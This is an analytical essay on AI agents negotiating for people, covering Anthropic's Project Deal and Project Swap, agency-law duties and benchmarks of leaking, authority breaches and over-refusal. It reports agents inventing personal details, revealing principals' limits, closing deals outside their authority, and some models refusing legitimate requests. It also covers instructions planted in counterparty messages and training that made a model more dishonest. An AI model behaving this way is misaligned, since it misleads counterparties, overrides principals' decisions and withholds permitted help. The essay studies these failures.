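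The gender and personality of the people who instructed the agents helped predict the results, even though the agents had no information about them. The effects were sometimes the opposite of those in negotiations between people, so someone who does badly in person may do well through an agent, and vice versa. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goals "machine fluency". According to notes on a talk about the study, a bad prompt only sets strict boundaries, such as a minimum and maximum price, while a good one gives a rich set of instructions.

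If that is right, accurate preferences in a prompt are not enough. Suppose a seller correctly states the limit, "don't go below $18,000", but doesn't tell the agent to get as much above it as possible. An agent that treats the limit as the goal will accept $18,100 and report success, even if the buyer would have paid $21,000.

The experiment can't show how much of this comes from the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the choice of model mattered when the prompts were the same. Imas and colleagues used a single model and found that results also depended on who wrote the prompt. A principal deciding whether to pay for a better model or spend an hour on better instructions would need an experiment that varies both.

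## Two experiments in which agents traded real goods

Anthropic has run two experiments relevant to this choice. In both, employees told Claude what they wanted, agents traded on their behalf, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Project Deal, the office market with the folding bicycle, ran in December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in April 2026. It published the second experiment, a book exchange called Project Swap, in September 2026.

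### One group of owners in four markets

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part in Project Deal. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes, asking what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software picked agents at random, and each one picked could list an item, make an offer or close a deal without consulting the person it represented.

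Four copies of this market ran in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

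### What the stronger model was worth

Because chance decided who got which model, many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Anthropic could therefore compare people with themselves, with the same goods to sell and the same instructions. For prices, it compared sales of the same item across markets. The ranges in the table follow from the estimates and p-values it reports. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were really equal.)

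| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 points |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

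The median item cost $12, so a price difference of about $2.50 is a fifth of a typical sale. The true advantage could be anything from a few cents to several dollars. The estimate may also be too high because, as Anthropic points out, agents chose which deals to make, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining better.

The two models' prices could differ from the first listing. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent working for the same owner listed it at $40 and came down to $35.

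When one person upgrades from Haiku to Opus, most of their price advantage comes at the other side's expense. If both the seller and the buyer upgrade, the estimated effects nearly cancel, and the price rises by 23 cents. The additional deals can benefit both sides, because those sales would not otherwise have happened.

It is harder to tell whether Opus agents created deals or took them from Haiku agents. dgallitelli, a blogger who went through the study's technical appendix, counts 364 deals in the two mixed markets and 782 in all four. If those counts are complete, the two all-Opus markets had 418 deals, 54 more than the mixed ones, which would fit the idea that stronger agents make more deals possible. But this difference is weak evidence, because the two all-Opus markets differed from each other by almost as much (186 deals in the real market and 232 in the other), despite having the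 same people, goods and model.

Simple price averages are no better a guide. Anthropic reports that items averaged $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model because the two averages cover different items. According to dgallitelli, Haiku sellers averaged $18.84 from Opus buyers. Taken at face value, this would make Haiku slightly better than Opus at selling to Opus.

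Anthropic also looked at whether telling agents to bargain aggressively affected the trades. According to dgallitelli, about 41% of participants gave this instruction. Their items were not detectably more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for the higher asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

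That adjustment is right if the aggressive sellers asked more because they owned better things. If they asked more for similar things, it removes part of the effect of bargaining hard, since one of the main ways to do that is to open with a high price. dgallitelli's conclusion that prompting was a placebo in this market goes too far. Participants chose their own instructions, and Claude read the interviews to decide which ones counted as aggressive, so this comparison can't rule out an effect as firmly as random assignment could have.

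### Whether people noticed

Anthropic says that people represented by the weaker model got worse deals and didn't notice. The evidence that they got worse deals is better than the evidence that they didn't notice.

The fairness ratings averaged about 4 for both models, on a scale that Anthropic describes as running from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the ends stood for the buyer and the seller, these averages could hide a real difference between the models. Suppose people rated Opus's sales 5 because the buyer paid too much, and its purchases 3 because the seller got too little. The average would be 4, the same as for an agent that never gained an advantage.

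In the survey, participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had put together. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 their Haiku bundle. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen 34.5% of the time. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's bundle for the result to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If 61% of people in general preferred their Opus bundle, as 17 of these 28 did, a survey of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. If 75% did, it would detect the preference three times in four. The result therefore makes an overwhelming preference for Opus unlikely but is compatible with a moderate one.

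The participants were also unusually well placed to notice the difference. They saw the results of all four markets, including both prices for the folding bicycle, whereas someone who uses an agent normally sees one deal. Even so, some may have missed the difference, and others may have seen it and not cared. At about five deals per person and $2.50 per deal, the better model improved a person's prices by roughly $13 in total, and whether the bundle contained the right bicycle could easily matter more. No one had to honor Haiku's deals either, because the real market ran entirely on Opus.

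Participants' satisfaction contains information that prices lack, because only the participants can judge whether their agents behaved as they wanted. One participant told Claude that the market would be full of coworkers, so it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". If his agent sold an item for $3 less than it could have, it may still have represented him well. Another participant's agent talked like an exasperated cowboy, as requested.

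Participants can't tell from a finished deal whether they could have got a better one. An owner who receives $38 for a bicycle doesn't know that the same buyer would have paid $65, and has no reason to be dissatisfied. Nearly half of the participants (46%) said they would pay for a service like this, which shows that they liked having an agent, but they had no way to know whether their agent was a good one.

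Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it, as is often the case with car repairs. If negotiating agents are like this, customers won't leave a bad one, and an agent's price will depend more on its reputation or manner than on its results. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of 180,098 negotiations, also sees a risk to equality. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business press, that Vaccaro thinks strong models could provide negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that differences in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

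### The second snowboard

The man whose agent bought him a snowboard he already owned noticed the mistake easily. This is the reverse of the bicycle case. Asking the owner how satisfied he was would reveal the mistake at once, but checking the price would not, because the agent could have got an excellent deal on a board the man had no use for.

A test of how well the agent had learned his taste would not have caught it either. He would presumably have ranked this snowboard near the top of a list, and so would his agent. A more accurate model of his taste would even have made the purchase more likely, because it should give the highest rating to the board he had already chosen for himself. Another hour of questions about how he likes to ride might not have stopped Claude from buying it, and asking whether he already had one would have been more useful.

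The purchase alone doesn't show what went wrong. Either the interview was at fault because he never mentioned his snowboard, or he did mention it and the agent failed to use the fact. Preventing another such purchase would require knowing which happened, because the two faults have different remedies.

Agents sometimes made things up to fill gaps in what they knew. In a long negotiation over a free day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and blamed a move to a new home, adding a detail about a chair. Anthropic calls these details confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The outing still took place. In a negotiation with more at stake, a counterparty might act on an invented fact about the principal, who wouldn't be there to correct it.

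### Project Swap

Project Deal's only record of what people wanted was the interviews that also instructed their agents, and all four markets used those interviews. If Claude misunderstood what somebody wanted, the same misunderstanding went into all four prompts, so comparing the markets could not reveal it. The experiment tested how well Opus and Haiku traded on a given description of a person, but not whether the description was right.

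Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) added an independent check by comparing each participant's ranking of ten books with their agent's ranking. Employees in six offices, 201 people according to Colliander, each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated trades on an open trading floor, with the aim of getting everyone a summer read they would enjoy.

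The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

It is less impressive as a basis for choosing a book. Suppose that a person's liking for the books and the agent's estimates of it both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r*. The share of pairs in the right order is then

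1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

and a share of 61% corresponds to a correlation of 0.34. A person's favourite among ten books is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. The book that the agent rates highest would be only 0.34 × 1.54, or 0.52, standard deviations better. An agent that matched 61% of pairs would therefore deliver about a third of the benefit of letting people choose for themselves. At 75% of pairs it would deliver about 70%.

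Guessing may also be too easy a standard, because an agent could get some pairs right by favouring popular books, without learning anything from the chat. Similarly, an agent that knew nothing about its principal matched most of the choices in Ellis and Huang's lotteries. But 100% is too hard a standard, because few people would put ten books in exactly the same order twice.

凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article, says the employees gave their ranked lists to the agents before trading. Anthropic instead describes the ranking as a way to score how well the agents represented people. Anthropic's description fits the 61% better, because an agent that had seen the list would have had no reason to get two pairs in five wrong.

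### Missing information or poor trading

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants. To tell how much of a shortfall comes from poor trading and how much from missing information, researchers need to know what people really wanted, which the rankings are meant to show.

Comparing three allocations of the books, each scored by the participants' own preferences, shows how much of the shortfall comes from wrong beliefs and how much from poor trading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible allocation scores 0.90 on average. The allocation that would be best if the agents' beliefs about their principals were true scores 0.65, because some of those beliefs are false. The allocation the agents actually reach scores 0.60. Wrong beliefs then account for 0.25 of the total shortfall of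 0.30 and poor trading for 0.05, so better haggling could recover at most 0.05.

The trading part of such a calculation can even be negative. If an agent wrongly believes that its principal loves military history and fails to get the military history, the principal may be better off. The florist who ended up with extra floor space similarly gained from an error.

A shortfall in information can arise because the person did not mention something, Claude did not ask about it, or the agent drew the wrong conclusion from what the person said. The 61% match rate combines the effects of all three. A longer chat would help with the first two causes, and a better model would help with the third.

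Project Swap's finding differs from Project Deal's, where the choice of trading model clearly affected prices, but the two are compatible. A buyer and seller who agree to trade a ruby can still bargain over a range of prices, so skilled haggling earns or saves money. When people swap books, there is no price to negotiate. The result is who gets which book, and that depends mainly on knowing who would like what.

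The researchers also suggest using this kind of measurement to vet AI agents. Colliander reports that they compare AI agents with human ones, such as American stockbrokers, who have to seek the best available price and pass a licensing exam. AI agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Unlike a licensing exam, which is taken once, this test would have to be repeated for every client. A client who ranks ten books for the test also provides better information than the chat did, and it would be wasteful not to let the agent use it. One solution is to keep a few of the client's answers back for the test and give the agent the rest.

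### Ruthless and cooperative agents

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Colliander, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

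If that scale ran in equal steps from a person's last choice among ten books to their first, 0.12 would be about one place in the ranking and 0.02 about a fifth of a place. So in this market, a principal would fairly clearly gain more from paying for a better model than from writing tougher instructions. This is less clear for instructions in general. Unlike "Be ruthless", an instruction such as "I've read everything by Le Carré" adds to what the agent knows about the person. Missing information was the market's main problem, so a few sentences of that sort might help more than a better model or tougher instructions, though the comparison between ruthless and cooperative agents doesn't test this.

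It is also unclear why Opus improved the result by 0.12. It may have bargained more skilfully, or it may have inferred more about people's taste from the same five minutes of conversation.

凤凰网 reports that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their ranking so that every agent would bring one home. This may explain why ruthless agents did better, since they benefit when others are willing to settle for less. Their advantage of 0.02 over cooperative agents therefore doesn't mean that everyone would gain 0.02 if all agents were ruthless.

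### What each design can show

| | Project Deal | Project Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 69, in one office | 201, in six offices |
| Goods | Over 500 items, sold for money | One book per person |
| What the agent learned from | Interview of under ten minutes | Five-minute chat |
| Independent record of preferences | None | Each person's ranking of ten books |
| Repetition | Four parallel markets | Dozens of reruns of each trading floor |
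| Who chose the bargaining style | The participants | The researchers |

The most important difference is that each agent in Project Swap ranked the books. When an agent gets a book its principal dislikes, the researchers can check where the agent ranked it. If the book was near the bottom, the agent traded badly or gave way to someone else, but if it was near the top, the agent misjudged what the person wanted. In Project Deal, either problem could have led to a disappointing purchase, and the researchers had only the participants' reactions as evidence.

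The ranking also has a limit, because participants ranked the books by their interests, which shows only what they expected to enjoy. A reader can put a novel first and give up on it after forty pages. Predicting the ranking perfectly is a reasonable goal for an agent, but it falls short of the actual enjoyment Anthropic was aiming for. The ranking would also miss a duplicate purchase like the snowboard if people ranked by taste alone and put a book they already owned near the top.

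Both experiments used a convenience sample of Anthropic employees, who know how Claude behaves and probably describe themselves to it more clearly than most people would. Those in Project Deal had volunteered and were spending money the company had given them, mostly on inexpensive items. Someone selling a car would presumably say more in the interview and take the result more seriously. All the agents were versions of Claude, so the experiments can't show what happens when a Claude agent negotiates with one from another company. The Claude models in Project Deal were also about a year old by late 2026.

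Anthropic also sells the models it tested and charges more for the better ones, so the finding that better models get better deals is convenient for it. Its other main finding, that customers may not be able to tell the difference, is much less convenient. dgallitelli notes that Anthropic did not preregister its plan for Project Deal and has not released the data, so outsiders can't check whether other analyses of the same deals would give the same results. This matters most for the price effects, whose p-values of 0.015 and 0.030 are close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that a different method could make them non-significant.

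The markets were also friendly. Anthropic says it did not try to make Project Deal competitive or adversarial, and it expects agents to face very different incentives when they deal with companies. The agent on the other side worked for a colleague, and everyone was going to meet afterwards to hand over the goods.

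## Loyalty, authority and confidentiality

An agent that sells a bicycle to a stranger or disputes a hospital bill will probably meet less goodwill than the agents in Anthropic's office market did. The other side may try to find out the principal's limit, invent a deadline or falsely claim that an offer is final. How the agent behaves under this pressure matters as well as the price it gets, and the law already sets standards of conduct for human agents.

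### What a human agent owes

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main rules from an influential summary of American agency law. Agents must act loyally for the principal's benefit, follow lawful instructions and stay within their actual authority. That authority covers what they reasonably believe the principal wants, given what the principal has said or done. They may not use or pass on the principal's confidential information for their own purposes or anyone else's.

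*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a further duty of candour, which requires agents to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal anything that the principal would want to know or that matters to the agent's duties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also lists a duty of care, which in a negotiation means diligence.

Suppose a bicycle's owner hires a broker to sell it. The broker must not sell below $450, must call the owner before accepting less than $500, and must not mention that the owner is moving abroad on Friday. The broker sells the bicycle for $480.

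| Duty | How the $480 sale could breach it |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | The broker takes $20 from the buyer for closing quickly. |
| Authority | The broker doesn't call, although the price is under $500. |
| Confidentiality | As a favour, the broker tells the buyer about the move. |
| Candour | The broker doesn't tell the owner that someone else offered $510. |
| Diligence | The broker accepts the buyer's first offer without trying for more. |

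The sale is within the owner's limit in every row. A limit rules out only the worst prices, and these duties mostly concern how the broker arrived at the price. The missed call may have cost the owner nothing, since the owner might have agreed to $480, but it is still a breach because the decision belonged to the owner.

The owner can consent to a conflict of interest such as the buyer's $20. But the broker must first disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the owner's judgment, and the consent must cover a specific deal or type of deal. A marketplace that supplies an AI agent and earns money from the other side could hardly meet this standard with a vague sentence in its terms of service.

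No owner can list everything a broker must not do, and Kolt points out that the duty of loyalty makes such a list unnecessary. That duty would be just as useful to someone writing a prompt for an AI agent. The comparison has limits, though, because a disloyal broker usually wants money, whereas Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The companies that build agents do have interests, and an agent might serve them by, for example, using a client's confidential information to train new models. A duty of candour is also hard to apply to a language model, because researchers can't reliably establish what information it has.

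### When a program exceeds its mandate

If the broker had sold the bicycle for $420, the owner might still have had to hand it over. Under the rule of apparent authority, a sale binds the owner if something the owner said or did led the buyer to reasonably believe that the broker could agree to it. The owner could then seek compensation from the broker. A buyer who knew about the $450 limit could not reasonably have believed this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains that questions about third parties depend largely on what those parties know about the agency relationship.

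An owner who uses a software agent has no broker to hold responsible. Kolt quotes the American Law Institute's comment that computer programs cannot be agents at common law and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, a program's $420 sale probably binds the owner much as the owner's own mistaken message would. The owner would have to bring any claim against the company that supplied the program. Kolt argues for new rules to divide liability among developers, operators and users.

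The comment includes the words "at present", and some legal scholars argue that programs with enough discretion should count as agents. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, sees a problem with this because a principal isn't liable for what an agent does outside its actual or apparent authority. If a program counted as an agent, a counterparty harmed by its most surprising actions might have a claim only against the program.

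### Checking the duties automatically

Even if the law does not impose these duties on software, they can serve as a test of how well an agent represents someone. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns them into checks that a computer can run on the record of a negotiation. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 252 situations, including refunds, insurance claims, rent disputes and private sales. Each has seven versions in which the other party uses different tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios.

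The agent's prompt contains the principal's limit and a better figure at which the agent may accept an offer without asking. It must ask before accepting an offer between the two. The prompt also includes sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis, and facts that would help the other side, such as a deadline. The principal tightens the limit on the third turn in 30% of the scenarios. In 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

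The counterparty follows a script. After each refusal, it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its offer and the most it will give. That maximum rises if the agent produces relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or takes the dispute to someone more senior where possible. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and stays there.

Liu counts a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality, and scores candour and diligence separately. The loyalty check is much narrower than the legal duty because it covers only deals below the client's limit, and a lawyer might call such a deal a breach of authority. Nobody in the test offers the agent a commission, so the test can't detect a conflict of interest.

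Liu ran 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 1,435 of the scenarios. For comparison, Liu wrote a simple program that shares harmless evidence, never reveals secrets, asks for someone senior when told an offer is final, and checks with the principal when it should. The table shows results for this program and some of the models.

| Agent | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit | Agreed to less than the limit |
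|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule-based program | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 33% | 5% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 70% | 48% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% | 3% |

The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of these involved at least one breach. This share ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Of the agreements with a breach, 29% were still better than the principal's limit, so a check on the price alone would have missed the breach. Models that closed more deals tended to have more faithful successes, but that is little help to a principal judging a single deal.

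All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit to the counterparty more often than they accepted a deal that broke it. Granite, for instance, almost never accepted too little but revealed the limit in nearly half of its negotiations. When a principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one.

Breaches of authority occurred in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. Some were harmless within the test, because the simulated principal would have approved any offer that met its limit, including those the agent accepted without asking. Real people set an ask-first range because they might say no. They may also answer late, change their minds or have given the wrong limit. The simulation leaves this out, so it measures how agents behave under perfectly clear instructions. That makes the 48% more worrying,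 since vague instructions would presumably make the duties harder to keep.

Planting instructions in the counterparty's messages was the most damaging tactic on average, lowering faithful success by 12 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterparty. Falsely claiming that an offer was final lowered it by 9 points, and starting very low and conceding slowly lowered it by 7. Fake deadlines and invented company policies had no detectable effect. When an institution refused to concede, the models asked for someone more senior in only 56% of cases, although they always could.

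### The price of revealing a limit

Liu measured the cost of disclosure with a paired test, running the careful program again in the same scenarios with one added sentence that stated its principal's limit. The measure is the normalised surplus:

(v − r) / (v* − r)

Here *v* is the value of the deal, *r* is the limit, and *v** is the best result a faithful agent could get. A failure to agree scores 0. If the bicycle owner's limit is $450 and the best achievable price is $550, a sale at $520 scores 0.70 and a sale at $450 scores 0. The careful program averaged 0.70 without the sentence and 0.00 with it, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 82% to 60%.

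The result is zero because the script tells the counterparty to offer exactly the revealed limit. The test measures how much surplus an agent loses by disclosing its limit to an opponent that exploits it fully. Liu also added a sentence revealing the limit to the first message of two small language models. In pairs of negotiations that reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and where the model had not revealed its limit on its own, the surplus fell by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. For the bicycle, that would be about $30 of a possible $100.

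Agents can reveal a client's limit without being asked for it. In one dispute over an internet bill, the provider offered a $140 credit. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best of the 17 models, replied that its client would settle for $165 but would file a formal complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The provider's agent settled at $145. Gemma could have threatened a complaint without revealing the $145 limit.

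Counterparties in real negotiations may be less ruthless. Liu cites *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, which found that language models often fail to exploit a known limit, so the fall from 0.70 to zero shouldn't be treated as typical today. That finding doesn't justify letting agents reveal limits, however, because newer models can profit from them, at least in the simple games that Erdogan and colleagues tested. Liu's checks also miss limits that agents reveal by paraphrase or through the pattern of their offers, so the total harm could be larger than the benchmark shows.

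### Diligence without results

An agent can keep all of a user's secrets and still do little for them. In May 2026, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* measured outcomes and diligence separately. Agents scheduled meetings or bought products for a user, dealing with another agent that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outcome score runs from 0 for the worst acceptable deal for the user to 1 for the best. The diligence score is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple program designed to act as a competent representative would.

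The four models tested almost always completed the task, but in the purchases all four had outcome scores at or near zero. GPT-4.1 was both careless and unsuccessful in 95% of the purchases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated diligently in roughly 90% of theirs and still got poor prices, which suggests that they lacked skill rather than effort. Instructions to work hard for the user raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in scheduling, but hardly helped GPT-4.1.

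The near-zero scores probably depend on the set-up. GPT-5.4 won 53% of the bargaining range against Zhang and colleagues' scripted counterparty. Microsoft's seller always opened above the buyer's limit, so a buyer's agent that accepted the first price within that limit would get almost nothing. Even so, a principal would find it hard to rely on an agent that gives up about half the range to one counterparty and nearly all of it to another.

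### Leaking too much and refusing too much

An agent that refuses every request keeps its principal's secrets but is useless. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) counts both leaking secrets and refusing reasonable requests as failures. In most situations in its benchmark, PrincipalBench, published in June 2026, a counterparty tries to extract a secret or a concession. In others, the principal asks for something reasonable, such as a summary of their own notes, and the agent can fail only by refusing.

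Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 situations with three prompts each, for 108 trials per run. Nine of the models failed in fewer than 20% of trials. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The last three rarely leaked anything (3% of trials) but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67%. The nine better models leaked something in 12% and failed to carry out legitimate requests in 14%.

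Qwen3.5-27B over-refused the most in this test, yet it revealed its principal's limit in a third of Liu's negotiations. The two tests use different prompts and formats, and Liu ran the model with its reasoning turned off, so a model's tendency to refuse or leak evidently depends on how people set it up.

Li and Shi tried to reduce both failures with a prompt containing seven rules, including that the agent should treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims it can't verify, refuse without describing what it is withholding, and never make an offer exactly at the limit. The prompt had no reliable effect across the nine better models and made the models that already refused too much worse. When Liu tried it on Qwen3.5-9B, breaches fell, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 59% to 26%, and faithful success dropped by 7 points.

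Li and Shi also trained small models to imitate a larger one that had the prompt. This reduced average failures from 47.8 to 39.2 per 108 trials as scored by the main judge, a language model, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 as scored by a second judge. Further rounds of training mostly reduced one kind of failure while increasing the other. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit, which no method they tried could overcome.

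There is good evidence for a trade-off, but weaker evidence that it is unavoidable. One of Li and Shi's own models, based on Llama, improved on both counts between the second and third rounds of training. Its leaks fell from 9 to 7 and its missed requests from 20 to 15, although these figures come from a single run. Li and Shi also found a simple partial remedy, which is to label each message as coming from the principal or from a third party. In a small test, this cut wrongful refusals from 9 in 12 to 3 in 12 without making leaks more likely. This makes sense because an agent that can tell its principal from the counterparty doesn't have to be suspicious of both.

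### Training that reduced both failures

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained agents against an opponent that tries to work out their secrets. The agent writes several replies to a message. A second language model, which has never seen the private information, reads each reply and lists what it can infer about the principal. The reward is

R = U − 0.5L

where *U* measures progress on the task, from 0 to 1, and *L* is the share of the private information that the opponent recovered, with more weight on the more damaging facts. A reply that completes the task and leaks everything earns 0.5. One that makes no progress and leaks nothing earns 0, so the agent can't score well by refusing. Completing the task without a leak earns 1.

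For comparison, Huang and colleagues applied Li and Shi's prompt and imitation method to the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

| Agent | Progress on the task | Private information leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 52% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B with Li and Shi's prompt | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B with Li and Shi's imitation training | 39% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B trained against the opponent | 60% | 19% |
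| GPT-5.5, untrained | 65% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, untrained | 66% | 11% |

Li and Shi's methods reduced leaks by making the agent less useful. The new training reduced leaks and made the agent more useful, and it did the same for two larger models. Prompts can sometimes do both too. A different loyalty prompt cut leakage by Llama-3.1-8B from 37% to 19% and slightly raised its task score, but it had no effect on another model of the same size.

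The trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, also improved a lot on PrincipalBench. Its missed requests fell from 42% to 11% of trials and its leaks from 12% to 10%, so most of the gain was in helpfulness. It had 11 leaks and 12 missed requests in 108 trials, compared with 7 and 15 for Li and Shi's best Llama model, so it did not clearly beat the best earlier result.

The main test also scored one reply at a time, so it could miss an agent that reveals little in each message but a lot over a whole negotiation. When the trained agents did leak information, they often supported a legitimate request with a fact nobody had asked for.

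Some problems can be solved without a better-trained model. Liu wrote ordinary code to block deals the agent had no authority to make, which eliminated nearly all of them in a test with Qwen3.5-9B. The code didn't read the messages, so disclosures didn't change.

Other training aims at better bargaining. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling task. In price negotiations, the share of its opening offers that were below the buyer's target rose from 3% to 78%. Its average utility across the six tasks was 0.627, compared with 0.613 for GPT-5.2. Utility here measures what the agent obtained, so an agent could score well while breaching any duty that doesn't affect the result.

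None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Liu tested only open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters and turned off or limited their reasoning, so the range of 6% to 75% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the best commercial agents. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show that stronger models leak less than small untrained ones but still leak. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints. Liu found no significant trend with size within the two model families tested for one, so size alone is not a reliable guide to leakage.

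### What loyalty allows against the other side

The scripted counterparty in Liu's test takes everything that a revealed limit allows, which would make it a good agent to have on your own side. If loyalty were an agent's only duty, it could exploit every weakness on the other side, including the other side's trust.

In agency law, the duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. Kolt cites a standard English text on the expectation that agents be honest with third parties as well as with the principal. An agent selling a road bicycle that has been in a crash cannot justify denying the crash by citing loyalty to the owner.

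Silence about the limit is different because the buyer has no claim to that information. A false statement about the limit, such as "the owner won't take less than $500", is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues consider it an open question where accepted strategic ambiguity becomes deception. One argument for allowing such bluffs is that buyers expect them and can test them by refusing to pay, which wouldn't expose a lie about a crash. The argument against is that people who believe bluffs lose money, as happened with the overstated limit in the piano market.

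Bluffing also poses a risk to the agent's own principal. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents unintentionally contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. If dishonesty learned in negotiation spreads to an agent's reports to its principal, the principal gets a better negotiator but less honest reports.

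Agents can often do well without bluffing. The careful program in Liu's test won 70% of the available surplus by withholding its limit, producing evidence and asking for someone senior. In Huang and colleagues' study, a judge and human reviewers checked samples of 500 replies and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them. The rates were similar before and after training, so the agents had not learned to keep secrets by lying.

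Liu's published scores don't count false claims to the counterparty, so an agent could lie throughout a negotiation and still be scored as a faithful success. A marketplace with independent records would make such lies easier to catch. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market with 100 agents, and its platform records each item's owner and condition as well as the agents' messages.

Exploiting a counterparty's mistakes raises a similar problem. If a buyer's agent reveals that it can pay $560, the seller's agent may reasonably hold out for close to that. But if the buyer's agent types $4,800 when it plainly means $480, accepting would do the seller little good, since the buyer would demand the money back. Planting instructions in messages to the other agent is worse than bluffing, because it is meant to stop that agent and the person it represents from deciding for themselves what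 to believe, which a bluff still lets them do. Vaccaro and colleagues' competition rewarded this trick, which is a reason not to choose agents by their winnings alone.

Many principals don't want to get as much money as possible, especially from people they know, such as the colleagues in Anthropic's office market. Microsoft acknowledges that its scores don't account for such relationships, although bargaining too hard can damage them.

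Kolt goes further and argues that AI agents should be loyal to broader social interests as well as to their users. If that meant balancing the two sides' interests, an agent could give away its principal's money to benefit the counterparty, and the principal might never know. Huang and colleagues instead treat truthfulness, the law and safety as fixed limits on what an agent may do for its principal. Under that rule, the agent answers the bicycle buyer honestly about the crash but works only for the owner, who can still tell it to give the buyer a bargain.

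## Consulting the person during the negotiation

Someone selling a bicycle may decide to lower the price after learning that the buyer is a student who lives next door. An agent following instructions the seller wrote a week earlier would not account for this change. It can keep up with what the seller wants only if the two communicate during the negotiation.

### What each kind of contact can correct

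| Contact | Example | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions given once | "Don't sell below $450." | Nothing, once the agent has started |
| Opening consultation | "Would you take less for a quick sale?" | A wrong weight or limit |
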